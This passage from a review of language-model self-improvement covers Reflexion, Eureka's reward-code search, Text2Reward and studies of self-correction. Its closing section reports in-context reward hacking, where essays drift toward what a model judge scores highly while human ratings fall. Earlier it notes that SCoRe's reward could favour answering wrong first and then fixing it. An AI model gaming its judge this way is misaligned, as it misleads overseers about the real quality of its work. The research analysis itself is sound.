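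This explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP in Python, but not why it lost ground. The Rust version of MBPP had about the same rate of wrong programs passing the tests, yet Reflexion improved the score there by 4.5 percentage points. When the agent's first program is wrong and the tests miss the fault, a single attempt would have failed too. To fall below the baseline, the agent must have turned some correct programs into incorrect ones, unless the two runs differed by chance. The fifth column shows how that could happen in Python, where 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, so the agent often had to reflect on an error that did not exist. The researchers considered these false alarms the less serious problem, because the agent might realise that the test was wrong and leave the program alone.

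The Reflexion paper then tests the method with parts removed on the 50 hard Rust problems, where GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52% because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing until it introduced errors. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60% because the agent's changes did not fix the errors that the tests and compiler caught. With both, the score rose to 68%.

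In this experiment, reflection therefore hurt performance when the agent had no reliable sign of failure, and having that sign without reflection did not help. But the gap between 60% and 68% is only four problems, and the paper gives no error bars for the comparison.

### A later rerun

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran Reflexion's published code on HumanEval and compared it with much simpler methods. One prompted GPT-4 for a new program, up to five times, whenever the last one failed the example tests in the problem description. Another did the same but gradually made the model's output more random. Neither used written criticism. The group ran each method five times on all 164 problems and repeated the comparison with an older version of GPT-4. The costs are for one pass through the benchmark.

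| Method | GPT-4, April 2024 | Cost | GPT-4, June 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| Retrying | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Retrying with rising randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |

With both versions, Reflexion did worse on average than a single attempt and cost at least twice as much. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the original evaluation had left out three problems that lack example tests, without reporting it. This omission alone cannot explain the difference from the published 91.0%, since failing all three would have lowered the score by less than two percentage points.

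The rerun undermines HumanEval as evidence that written criticism was responsible for Reflexion's gains, because retrying without criticism did at least as well. It does not isolate the effect of reflection, though, because the tests also differed. The retrying methods used example tests written by people, while Reflexion's loop also relies on tests that the model writes, so better tests may explain part of the gap. Kapoor's group left open whether reflection helps with harder programming tasks.

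These scores are now out of date. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that leading models score 95% or above on both HumanEval and MBPP, and that neither benchmark separates them any longer. It attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmarks. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports a lower best score on MBPP, 86.2%, but 97.4% on the Python part of a HumanEval variant. An improvement from 80% to 91% in 2023 gives little idea of how much reflection would help a model that solves nearly all the problems on its first attempt.

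### An online shop and a weak model

Reflexion made no real difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tried 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They conclude that the method cannot solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. In ALFWorld, the text on the screen shows the agent what it can do next, but in WebShop the agent has to come up with precise search terms. If it keeps trying similar ones, it has little new to reflect on.

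Reflexion also failed with a weak model. The open model starchat-beta solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it, averaged over eight runs. Madaan and colleagues saw similar problems when they tried Self-Refine with another small model, Vicuna-13B. It had trouble writing feedback in the required format, and even when the researchers supplied the feedback, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation. A model therefore needs to be able to use criticism as well as write it.

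### How far this is policy optimisation

Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion as policy optimisation in natural language. They write the policy as π_θ with parameters θ = {Mₐ, mem}, where Mₐ is the actor and mem is the contents of its memory, and only the memory changes. They call a reflection a "semantic" gradient signal because it gives the agent a direction in which to improve.

Some of this is literally true. A language model's actions depend on its prompt, so adding a reflection to the prompt changes the policy. A score triggers this change. Reflexion can also draw a lesson from a single failed attempt, whereas some training methods, such as GRPO, learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

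However, the gradient is only a metaphor. A policy gradient method calculates its update from the scores, averaging over many attempts to reduce the effect of luck. The self-reflection model writes its advice after reading one attempt, and no calculation connects that advice to a higher expected reward. The advice can be right, irrelevant (as with the order of the mug and the lamp) or, as the Rust experiment without tests suggests, harmful.

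The agent's learning is also much more limited than weight training, which can combine lessons from millions of attempts and apply them in every later episode. Reflexion's memory holds at most a few paragraphs, and the main experiments tested whether those paragraphs helped with the task they were written about, so the method as tested was closer to retrying with hints than to training a policy.

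Retrying with hints is still useful when an agent can safely attempt a task several times and can tell when it has failed. Developers still use the design for this reason and because it avoids the cost of training. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combines ReAct with Reflexion. An evaluator scores the agent after each action, and the agent writes a new plan if the score is zero. It keeps at most three of these plans in memory, as in the original ALFWorld experiments.

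## Eureka: searching for reward code with a language model (2023)

Language to Rewards let GPT-4 choose among reward terms that people had written in advance. In October 2023, Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and three universities published Eureka, in which GPT-4 writes the whole reward function as Python code. GPT-4's first attempt is often poor and sometimes does not run, so Eureka generates many versions, trains a policy on each, and has GPT-4 improve the best one. The loop resembles Reflexion's, except that GPT-4 revises a reward program rather than its own plan, and the task's fitness function provides an outside measure of success.

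### The search

Eureka starts with a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward code it may contain. To save space, a script extracts only the part that computes the robot's observations. For a humanoid, this part names the variables for the torso's position and velocity, the joint angles and so on, which GPT-4 can then use in a reward. The prompt otherwise contains only general advice, such as to return each component of the reward separately along with the total. It includes no example rewards and no hints about the task. One run goes as follows:

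1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other.
2. Eureka trains one policy on each program that runs, using PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm.
3. The fitness function scores each policy.
4. Eureka picks the program whose policy scored highest and compiles a summary of how training on it went, called the *reward reflection*.
5. GPT-4 reads this program and its reflection and writes 16 revised programs, which go back to step 2.

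A run lasts five rounds and returns the best program from any of them. Each round builds on the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one, and GPT-4's prompt includes no older history. Ma's group does five independent runs for every task, in case one gets stuck on a poor design.

This adds up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 policy trainings per task, or somewhat fewer, since Eureka cannot train on a program that crashes. Writing 16 programs at once makes it unlikely that all of them will crash. If each had a 50% chance of failing, all 16 would fail once in 65,536 rounds. In every environment the researchers tried, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

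Each candidate reward program gets only one training run. Results in reinforcement learning vary from run to run, so a program can score highest in a round partly by luck. Eureka therefore trains five new policies on the final reward and reports their average score.

### Reward reflection

A fitness score shows how well a reward worked but not which part was at fault. Because every program returns its reward components separately, Eureka can record each component's value at regular intervals during training, along with the fitness score. The reward reflection consists of these numbers and some fixed advice on reading them. Under this advice, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, rescale, rewrite or drop a component that barely changes, and scale down a component that is much larger than the others. Ordinary code compiles the reflection and GPT-4 only interprets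 it, whereas in Reflexion a language model writes the reflection itself.

In one example, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible. GPT-4's reward had two terms, e^v for the forward velocity v and e^h for the torso height h. During training, the velocity term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 identified the height term as having little effect and, among other changes, replaced e^v with e^(v/5). A velocity that had given a reward of 204 now gave about 2.9, so the two terms were of similar size. GPT-4 also added a penalty for large actions. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

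### One reward through three edits

Ma and colleagues illustrate the kinds of change GPT-4 makes with a reward for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. The first version is

R = e^(−20d) + m

where d is meant to measure the rotation error, from 0 to 1, and m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

The first edit raises a constant from 20 to 30. At an error of 0.1, this lowers the rotation term from 0.14 to 0.05, so the hand has to bring the object closer to the target to earn the same reward.

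The second edit changes the form of a term, replacing m with e^(−10m). As printed, the first version gives a higher reward when the fingertips are farther from the object, and the edit reverses that. The new term is 1 when the distance is zero and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1.

The third edit adds a term, p, which depends on how fast the object is spinning. If the angular speed ω is above 0.5, then p = e^(−5(ω − 0.5)), and otherwise p = 0. With new weights, the reward becomes

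R = 0.5e^(−30d) + 0.3e^(−10m) − 0.2p

GPT-4 named the new term "angular velocity penalty", but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. The value of p is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and below 0.001 at a speed of 2, so a fast spin is barely penalized.

GPT-4 wrote a term of the same form in an actual run on this task and explained that it would penalise large angular velocities. The best policy's score then rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. The term may have helped by discouraging the hand from crossing the threshold at all, or the gain may be luck, since each score comes from a single training run. Either way, GPT-4's explanation was wrong. Ma and colleagues rightly point out that Eureka's code is cleaner and easier to inspect than the human-written code, but a reader who trusted the variable names would have misunderstood this reward.

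### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 robots. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, including balancing a pole on a cart, hovering with a quadcopter, opening a cabinet and running. The other 20 came from the Dexterity benchmark, in which two simulated human-like hands pass objects, lift a pot or open a bottle. The benchmarks supplied the fitness functions, which measure forward progress in the running tasks and mostly record just success or failure in Dexterity.

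The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with the shaped rewards that came with the benchmarks, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They also trained policies directly on the fitness function, as a "sparse" baseline. For the Isaac tasks they report a *human-normalised score*:

score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

If the sparse reward leads to a fitness of 2, the human reward to 6 and Eureka's to 8, Eureka's score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5. The human reward's score is 1 whenever it leads to a higher fitness than the sparse reward.

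The headline result is that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", but this figure counts ties as wins. Eureka's rewards did better than the human rewards or about as well on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, for a total of 24 out of 29. The human rewards were better on the other five Dexterity tasks.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. A few tasks had extreme scores, such as 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward, so the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This stops a single task from dominating the average, but it also means that any reward worse than the sparse baseline would count as 0.

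Eureka also far outperformed Language to Rewards on the harder tasks, although the two performed similarly on simple ones such as pole balancing. Ma's group had built the templates for Language to Rewards partly from components of the human rewards, which should have helped that method. Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had generated the same number of programs. This supports the case for free-form code, but the comparison used PPO instead of the motion optimiser that Yu and colleagues had designed Language to Rewards to work with.

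Some of the official task descriptions were muddled. For example, the task described for DoorCloseInward is to open a closed door. A model that relies only on such a description may write a reward for the wrong behaviour. Eureka is partly protected because the fitness function gives a low score to any policy that does the opposite of what the benchmark measures.

### What revision and reflection add

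To test whether revision helped, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 programs in a single round and compared the best one with the result of two ordinary rounds of 16. Two rounds did better on both benchmarks, and the group concluded that the evolutionary search is "indispensable". The experiment shows that revising beats making more first attempts at a budget of 32 programs, but the group did not compare a full run of five rounds with 80 first attempts.

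In another test, GPT-4 received only the fitness scores recorded during training, without the values of the reward's components. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more for robots with many joints. This is better evidence for written feedback than most of the Reflexion experiments provide, because both versions of Eureka had the same measure of success and differed only in how detailed the feedback was. However, that detail was a table of measurements, and GPT-4 did not have to diagnose a failure from memory.

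Eureka's scores dropped when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, but they still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks. Eureka also worked in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where a humanoid trained with its reward reached a forward velocity of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for one trained with the official reward.

### Rewards unlike the human ones

To check whether GPT-4 had simply reproduced the human rewards in different words, Ma's group computed both Eureka's reward and the human reward for situations that arose during training on the Isaac tasks, then measured the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward produced much better policies. The group takes these cases as evidence that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design that go against human intuition.

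That is one possible explanation, but one of the published examples suggests a less flattering one. In a reward for turning an object, GPT-4's code computes a number q from the object's orientation and the target orientation. It is 1 or −1 when they match (the sign is arbitrary) and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The code then replaces q with the smaller of q and 1 − q and calculates

e^(−0.5 · min(q, 1 − q))

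This gives 1 for an object half a turn away from the target, and either 1 or 1.65 for a perfect match, depending on the sign of q. According to a comment in the code, the calculation keeps the value between 0 and 1, but this is false when q is negative. The policy trained on this reward had a normalised score of 1.45, and the reward's correlation with the human one was −0.26. The negative correlation may therefore come partly from a mistake that happened not to prevent learning.

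Low correlation is also weak evidence of new behaviour, because a designer can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is best, as the theorem on potentials shows. But the correlations make it unlikely that GPT-4 copied the human rewards, at least on the harder tasks.

### Pen spinning

Ma's group also tried spinning a pen with a simulated five-fingered hand, a task for which the benchmarks had no reward. They defined a spin as a repeating sequence of orientations, each of which the pen has to reach before the next one becomes the target.

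A policy trained from scratch on this spinning sequence could not complete a single cycle, even with a reward from Eureka. The researchers therefore used *curriculum learning*, in which an agent learns an easier task first. They trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it on the spinning sequence with the same reward. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Without the second stage of training, the policy could not complete one cycle.

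The researchers describe this as the first time a simulated hand of this type has performed such tricks. All three policies used Eureka's reward, so the experiment shows that the curriculum was necessary, but not whether a human-written reward would have worked with the same curriculum.

### How far the rewards are "human-level"

The title of the Eureka paper describes its reward design as "human-level". For each task, the main results compare one finished human reward with the best of up to 400 candidates from five restarts. Eureka had tested each candidate on the same fitness function that determined the final score. Choosing a reward this way fits the formal definition of reward design, but the human rewards did not go through the same search. The people who wrote them probably tried several versions. One of the human rewards that Ma and colleagues reprint contains many disabled lines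 of code, which suggests some trial and error. A fairer test would also give an expert 400 training runs, or use that many runs to vary the constants in the human reward automatically.

The training settings, on the other hand, favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned PPO for those rewards and Eureka had to use the same settings. This could matter a great deal, as Booth's experiments with the discount factor showed. The two biases work in opposite directions, but nobody measured the size of either, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

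Another experiment shows that some of the human rewards were far from optimal. The researchers used a human reward in place of Eureka's first round and let GPT-4 revise it. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the human reward and the one Eureka usually produced. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The human reward already included the relevant distances, but the term for bringing the kettle's spout to the bucket was small, and GPT-4 gave it more weight. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

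There is therefore good evidence that Eureka, with hundreds of training runs and a fitness function, could find rewards at least as good as the published human ones on most of these tasks. GPT-4 alone did not match them, since its first-round rewards were worse on average. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later compared methods of this kind under equal training budgets.

GPT-4 may also have seen the benchmarks, including their rewards, in its training data. Ma's group replies that both benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so it is unlikely to have learned much about them. This argument is stronger for Dexterity, which dates from 2022, than for the Isaac tasks. The researchers acknowledge that many of the Isaac tasks were already common in reinforcement learning research, so GPT-4 could have seen earlier versions of their rewards elsewhere.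 They measured the correlations partly for this reason, but the correlations were highest on the simpler tasks and so offer the least reassurance there.

### Comments from people

A fitness function can measure how fast a humanoid runs but not easily whether it runs naturally. In a variant of Eureka, a person watches the trained policy and writes a comment that replaces the reward reflection. GPT-4 writes one program per round, so each comment requires only one new training run.

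The researchers published the whole exchange for the running humanoid. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps, and the person asked for something more like running. GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs and staying upright, and the next policy walked like a duck, with its torso very low. After another comment, GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unequally but dropped the low-torso penalty, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

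Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order and chose the one they preferred. One showed the humanoid trained with these comments, and the other showed the best humanoid from the ordinary version of Eureka. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although its forward velocity was lower (5.58 versus 7.53).

This result would be fairly unlikely if the students had no real preference, but it covers only one pair of videos. The ordinary humanoid was also trained only for speed, so it is unsurprising that it looked less natural. Still, the study shows that a few plain comments can improve something the fitness function leaves out. It also shows a drawback of working without a fitness function, since the person had to notice unaided that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier correction.

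### Text2Reward

A month before Eureka, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described another system in which GPT-4 writes free-form reward code. It relies more than Eureka on human preparation and comments, and much less on search.

| | Eureka | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the environment | Source code extracted by a script | Outline in Python classes, written by an expert |
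| Example rewards in the prompt | None | None, or one from a similar task |
| Programs per round | 16 | One |
| Basis for revision | Training statistics, or a person's comments | Error messages, then a person's comments |
| Selection by a fitness function | Yes | No |

The expert's outline lists the objects in the environment and their properties, such as a cube's position, its velocity and a function that checks whether it is still, each with a short comment. The prompt also describes the usual parts of a reward for handling objects and includes advice to reward the task in stages. Before training, the system runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4. This step reduced the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. It catches errors such as invented variable names, but not a reward that runs properly and teaches the wrong behavior.

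On 13 of 17 simulated tasks with robot arms, policies trained on these rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written ones. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards. The system also taught two simpler robots six movements, including a backflip, with success rates between 94% and 100%. The researchers judged success from videos. Policies trained in simulation also picked up and stacked cubes on a real robot arm.

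One experiment tested whether rewards need stages. The researchers took expert-written rewards and removed every "if" statement, leaving a plain sum of terms, as in Language to Rewards. These still worked for three simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, but failed on three harder ones. This helps explain why a fixed list of terms was too restrictive. A robot pushing a chair, for example, should be rewarded for moving it in the right direction only after approaching it.

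The task of stacking cube A on cube B and letting go shows the value of comments most clearly. With GPT-4's first reward, the robot stacked the cube but kept holding it. At each step it earned about 3 points for holding the cube in the right place, and it would have earned 5 after letting go. When a person commented that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 changed these values to about 5 and 10, and the robot sometimes succeeded. GPT-4 also added a bonus for releasing the cube, but put it in code that runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot could never earn it.

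A second comment asked for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably". The success rate eventually rose from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had based its first program on an example from another task. Comments helped less when it had started without an example. Xie's group argues that people can give such feedback without knowing anything about programming or reinforcement learning. But the researchers wrote the comments themselves, and few people without that knowledge would ask for a denser reward.

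### What Eureka needs

Eureka's search is practical only with a fast simulator. Isaac Gym runs both the simulation and the training on graphics processors and can make learning a thousand times faster. Even so, a Eureka run took up to a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, and the experiments used five runs per task. Xie and colleagues, who did not optimise their simulators for speed, needed half an hour to 10 hours to train one policy. At that rate, 400 trainings would take 200 to 4,000 hours on one of their machines. Later methods reduced the number of trainings. NVIDIA released Eureka's code with the paper so developers could try it in Isaac Gym.

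The reward code also needs state variables such as the position of every fingertip, which a simulator knows exactly but a real robot has to estimate with cameras and other sensors. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest training in simulation and then transferring the policy to a real robot. Their evidence was a preliminary experiment in which a real robot learned to hop.

Eureka also needs someone to write a fitness function that can score every policy. For opening a cabinet, this takes one line of code that checks whether the door has moved far enough. Other behaviour is hard to specify mathematically, and Ma and colleagues give the example of "running in a stable gait". People can comment on the behaviour instead, but then someone has to watch a video after every round. The researchers proposed giving the videos to a vision-language model that would write the comments, and later work looked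 for ways to do without a ready-made fitness function.

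## When a model's criticism of its own work fails (2023–2026)

Eureka used a fitness function to catch GPT-4's mistakes, and Reflexion made Rust programs worse when its agent reflected without tests. From 2023 on, several groups studied what happens when a language model has only its own judgement for finding its mistakes.

### Why self-criticism might not work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer the first time. The model has no new information when it criticizes its own answer. If noticing a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, the criticism is no more reliable than the answer. Prompting the model to find problems may then lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one.

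The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, give the example of the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers. Finding a solution for 4, 7, 8 and 8 takes some searching, but confirming that (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24 is easy. Lists are also easy to check. A model that has named ten politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is simpler than producing the list.

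Many word problems, by contrast, are about as hard to check as to solve. In one from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which gave nine bags and a cost of $18. But the 0.75 already allows for the absences, so she needs 12 bags, for $24. The arithmetic in the wrong answer is correct, so to find the mistake a checker has to work out what the 0.75 means, which is the only hard part of the problem. GPT-3.5 did find the mistake when told to look for problems with its answer, but a model working alone would get the same instruction after a correct answer.

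The argument also does not account for the fact that a model's output is partly random. A model that answers wrongly once may answer correctly on another try, and the most common of several answers is often correct. Self-criticism therefore has to produce better results than asking the model the same question again.

### Reasoning with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop once the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory.

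| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

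Every score rose with the answer key but fell below its starting point after two rounds without it. As in Reflexion's HotpotQA runs, the key keeps right answers from being changed, and on a multiple-choice test it also rules out wrong options. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model guessing at random among the untried options would fix half its mistakes in two more attempts. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with reviews.

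How much self-review reduced accuracy depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. After two rounds, Llama 2 lost at least 20 percentage points on GSM8K with each of the three review prompts. GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% with the mildest prompt, a difference of one problem out of 200. For the stronger models, the evidence that review did not help is therefore better than the evidence that it did harm.

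Review also takes extra model calls, which could be used for voting instead. Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and majority voting 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%. The group did not run the same test for a model reviewing its own work. But one round of review takes three calls and left a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 at 75.1%, whereas a vote among three answers gave 82.5%.

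Some earlier gains from self-correction came from an incomplete first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tests requires a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, although the feedback did. In a rerun, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt required all of them, the share was 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues class a shorter version of this task as one where self-correction should work, since it is easy to check whether a word is present. GPT-3.5 still made its texts worse, so self-correction can fail even on an easily checked task if the model checks it badly.

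Their survey, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, found no major study in which prompted self-criticism improved answers on general tasks under fair conditions. They consider a test fair if it withholds the answer key and starts from the best first answer the model can give. Answers did improve when they were unusually easy to check, when a reliable outside source supplied the feedback, or when developers had trained the model on large amounts of correction data. Models could generally use good feedback but had trouble producing it.

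### Explaining why a program fails

When a model repairs code, tests can show whether a program works, but the model still has to explain the failure. Olausson, Inala and colleagues studied this step in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). A model wrote several programs and ran them on the task's full set of tests. For each failure, it read the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. The researchers compared the results with those from the same number of fresh programs.

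On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, GPT-4's success rate with ten initial programs and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh programs. Repair worked better from a varied set of programs, probably because one of them was more likely to be nearly right. These comparisons leave out the text of the explanations, and that omission favours repair, but the trends were the same when all the text was counted.

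Better explanations made a larger difference. Weaker models improved at every budget when a stronger model explained their errors. Sixteen people wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two for each program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

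GPT-4 repaired the same programs using either its own explanations or human ones, so the difference in results comes from the explanations. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 human ones. People expressed uncertainty in seven explanations, while GPT-4 never did. Only two human explanations contained code that GPT-4 could have copied.

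### Checks from outside the model

One remedy is to give the model new information. In Gou, Shao and colleagues' *CRITIC* (2023), the model answers a question, searches the web for evidence, writes a critique from what it finds, and answers again, making at most three corrections. The table shows ChatGPT's F1 scores on three sets of factual questions. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for overlapping words. With ReAct, the model already searches while working out its first answer.

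| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Critique without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Critique with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |
| ReAct | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| ReAct, then critique with search | 72.2 | 81.8 | 50.0 |

Most of the gain came from the search results. Critique without search helped ChatGPT a little but made almost no difference to an older model, text-davinci-003. Kamoi and colleagues object to some other studies because a model that can search during correction could have searched before answering. The last two rows address this objection by adding critique to ReAct, which already searches before giving its answer. Critique still helped a lot on two of the three question sets, but added nothing on HotpotQA.

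A code interpreter helped less. On GSM8K, where ChatGPT wrote a short program to calculate each answer, CRITIC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. An interpreter reports crashes and results, but a program that misreads the gift-bag problem runs without crashing and prints 18.

### Separately trained critics

Another response is to train a different model as the critic. REFINER, a system in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, uses a small model trained on 20,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples to comment on GPT-3.5's reasoning. Other systems use a single model trained to write, criticise and revise, often on more than 100,000 examples of feedback from people or stronger models. This is expensive, and for the most capable models there may be no stronger model to supply the examples.

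A separate critic also needs skill in the subject it judges. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that a language model's skill as a judge correlates closely with its skill at solving problems, especially in mathematics and coding. Judges trained to output only a score often do worse on subjects, difficulty levels or answer formats that differ from their training data. A critic that works well on school mathematics may therefore be of little use on harder problems.

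### Training a model to correct itself

Reinforcement learning can instead reward successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, in which a model answers, receives a standard instruction to fix any errors it may have made, and answers again. Training uses an answer key, but the finished model has to correct itself without one.

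Training models on examples of successful corrections achieved little. Models learned to fix another model's typical errors instead of their own, or stopped changing their answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led models to stop changing their answers, because a model can score well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

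r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

before a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and spoiling a right one earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. But two right answers earn only 2, so the reward as written favours getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. The corridor robot had a similar incentive to back away from its dock. The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but there is no matching bonus for the first answer, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover it.

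The loophole does not seem to have caused trouble in practice. Gemini 1.5 Flash's first-answer accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 52.6% to 60.0% after training. Its accuracy had dropped by 11.2 percentage points between first and second answers before training, but afterwards it rose by 4.4. Most of this change came from spoiling fewer right answers, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro did learn to fix more errors, and the share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

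With a budget of 32 answers per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using SCoRe to revise each of 16 answers before the vote raised it by 10.5 points. The researchers trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs with feedback from tests. The model has three attempts at each problem and receives the results of a public set of tests after each failure. Its reward depends on whether its last program passes both the public tests and a private set. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, this training raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1%.

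Before training, test results hardly helped the model. It solved 26.2% of the problems with three independent attempts, only about one point less than with feedback, and when given feedback it often repeated its previous program. After training, it solved 30.3% with independent attempts, so training had made it better at programming but had improved its use of feedback much more. To check that the model was using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from an unrelated problem, and the model became much worse at repairing programs. Training helped less when the model was allowed 100 programs, raising the success rate from 50.3% to 54.5%.

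Developers have since made correction part of general training. In an update to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained by reinforcement learning to recognise its mistakes and refine its reasoning. The negative results above come from models without such training, so they do not show that the reasoning models of 2026 cannot find their own errors. In September 2026, Tayal and colleagues still described circular feedback as the main challenge for self-critique, but they rely largely on the studies by Huang, Olausson and Kamoi, which predate reasoning models. Their point about missing knowledge depends less on the generation of model, because reviewing an answer will not supply a fact the model lacks. They also warn that a model can receive an accurate error message and still attribute the error to the wrong part of its work.

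### When the judge's scores rise and quality falls

Repeated self-criticism can also go wrong gradually. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both author and judge, starting with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators scored every version using the same criteria, with three per essay, and none saw two versions from the same run.

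With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*, because the author's text drifts towards what earns a high score while the model's weights stay the same. The judge's scores and the human scores both rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or eventually fell.

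The effect was stronger under some conditions than others:

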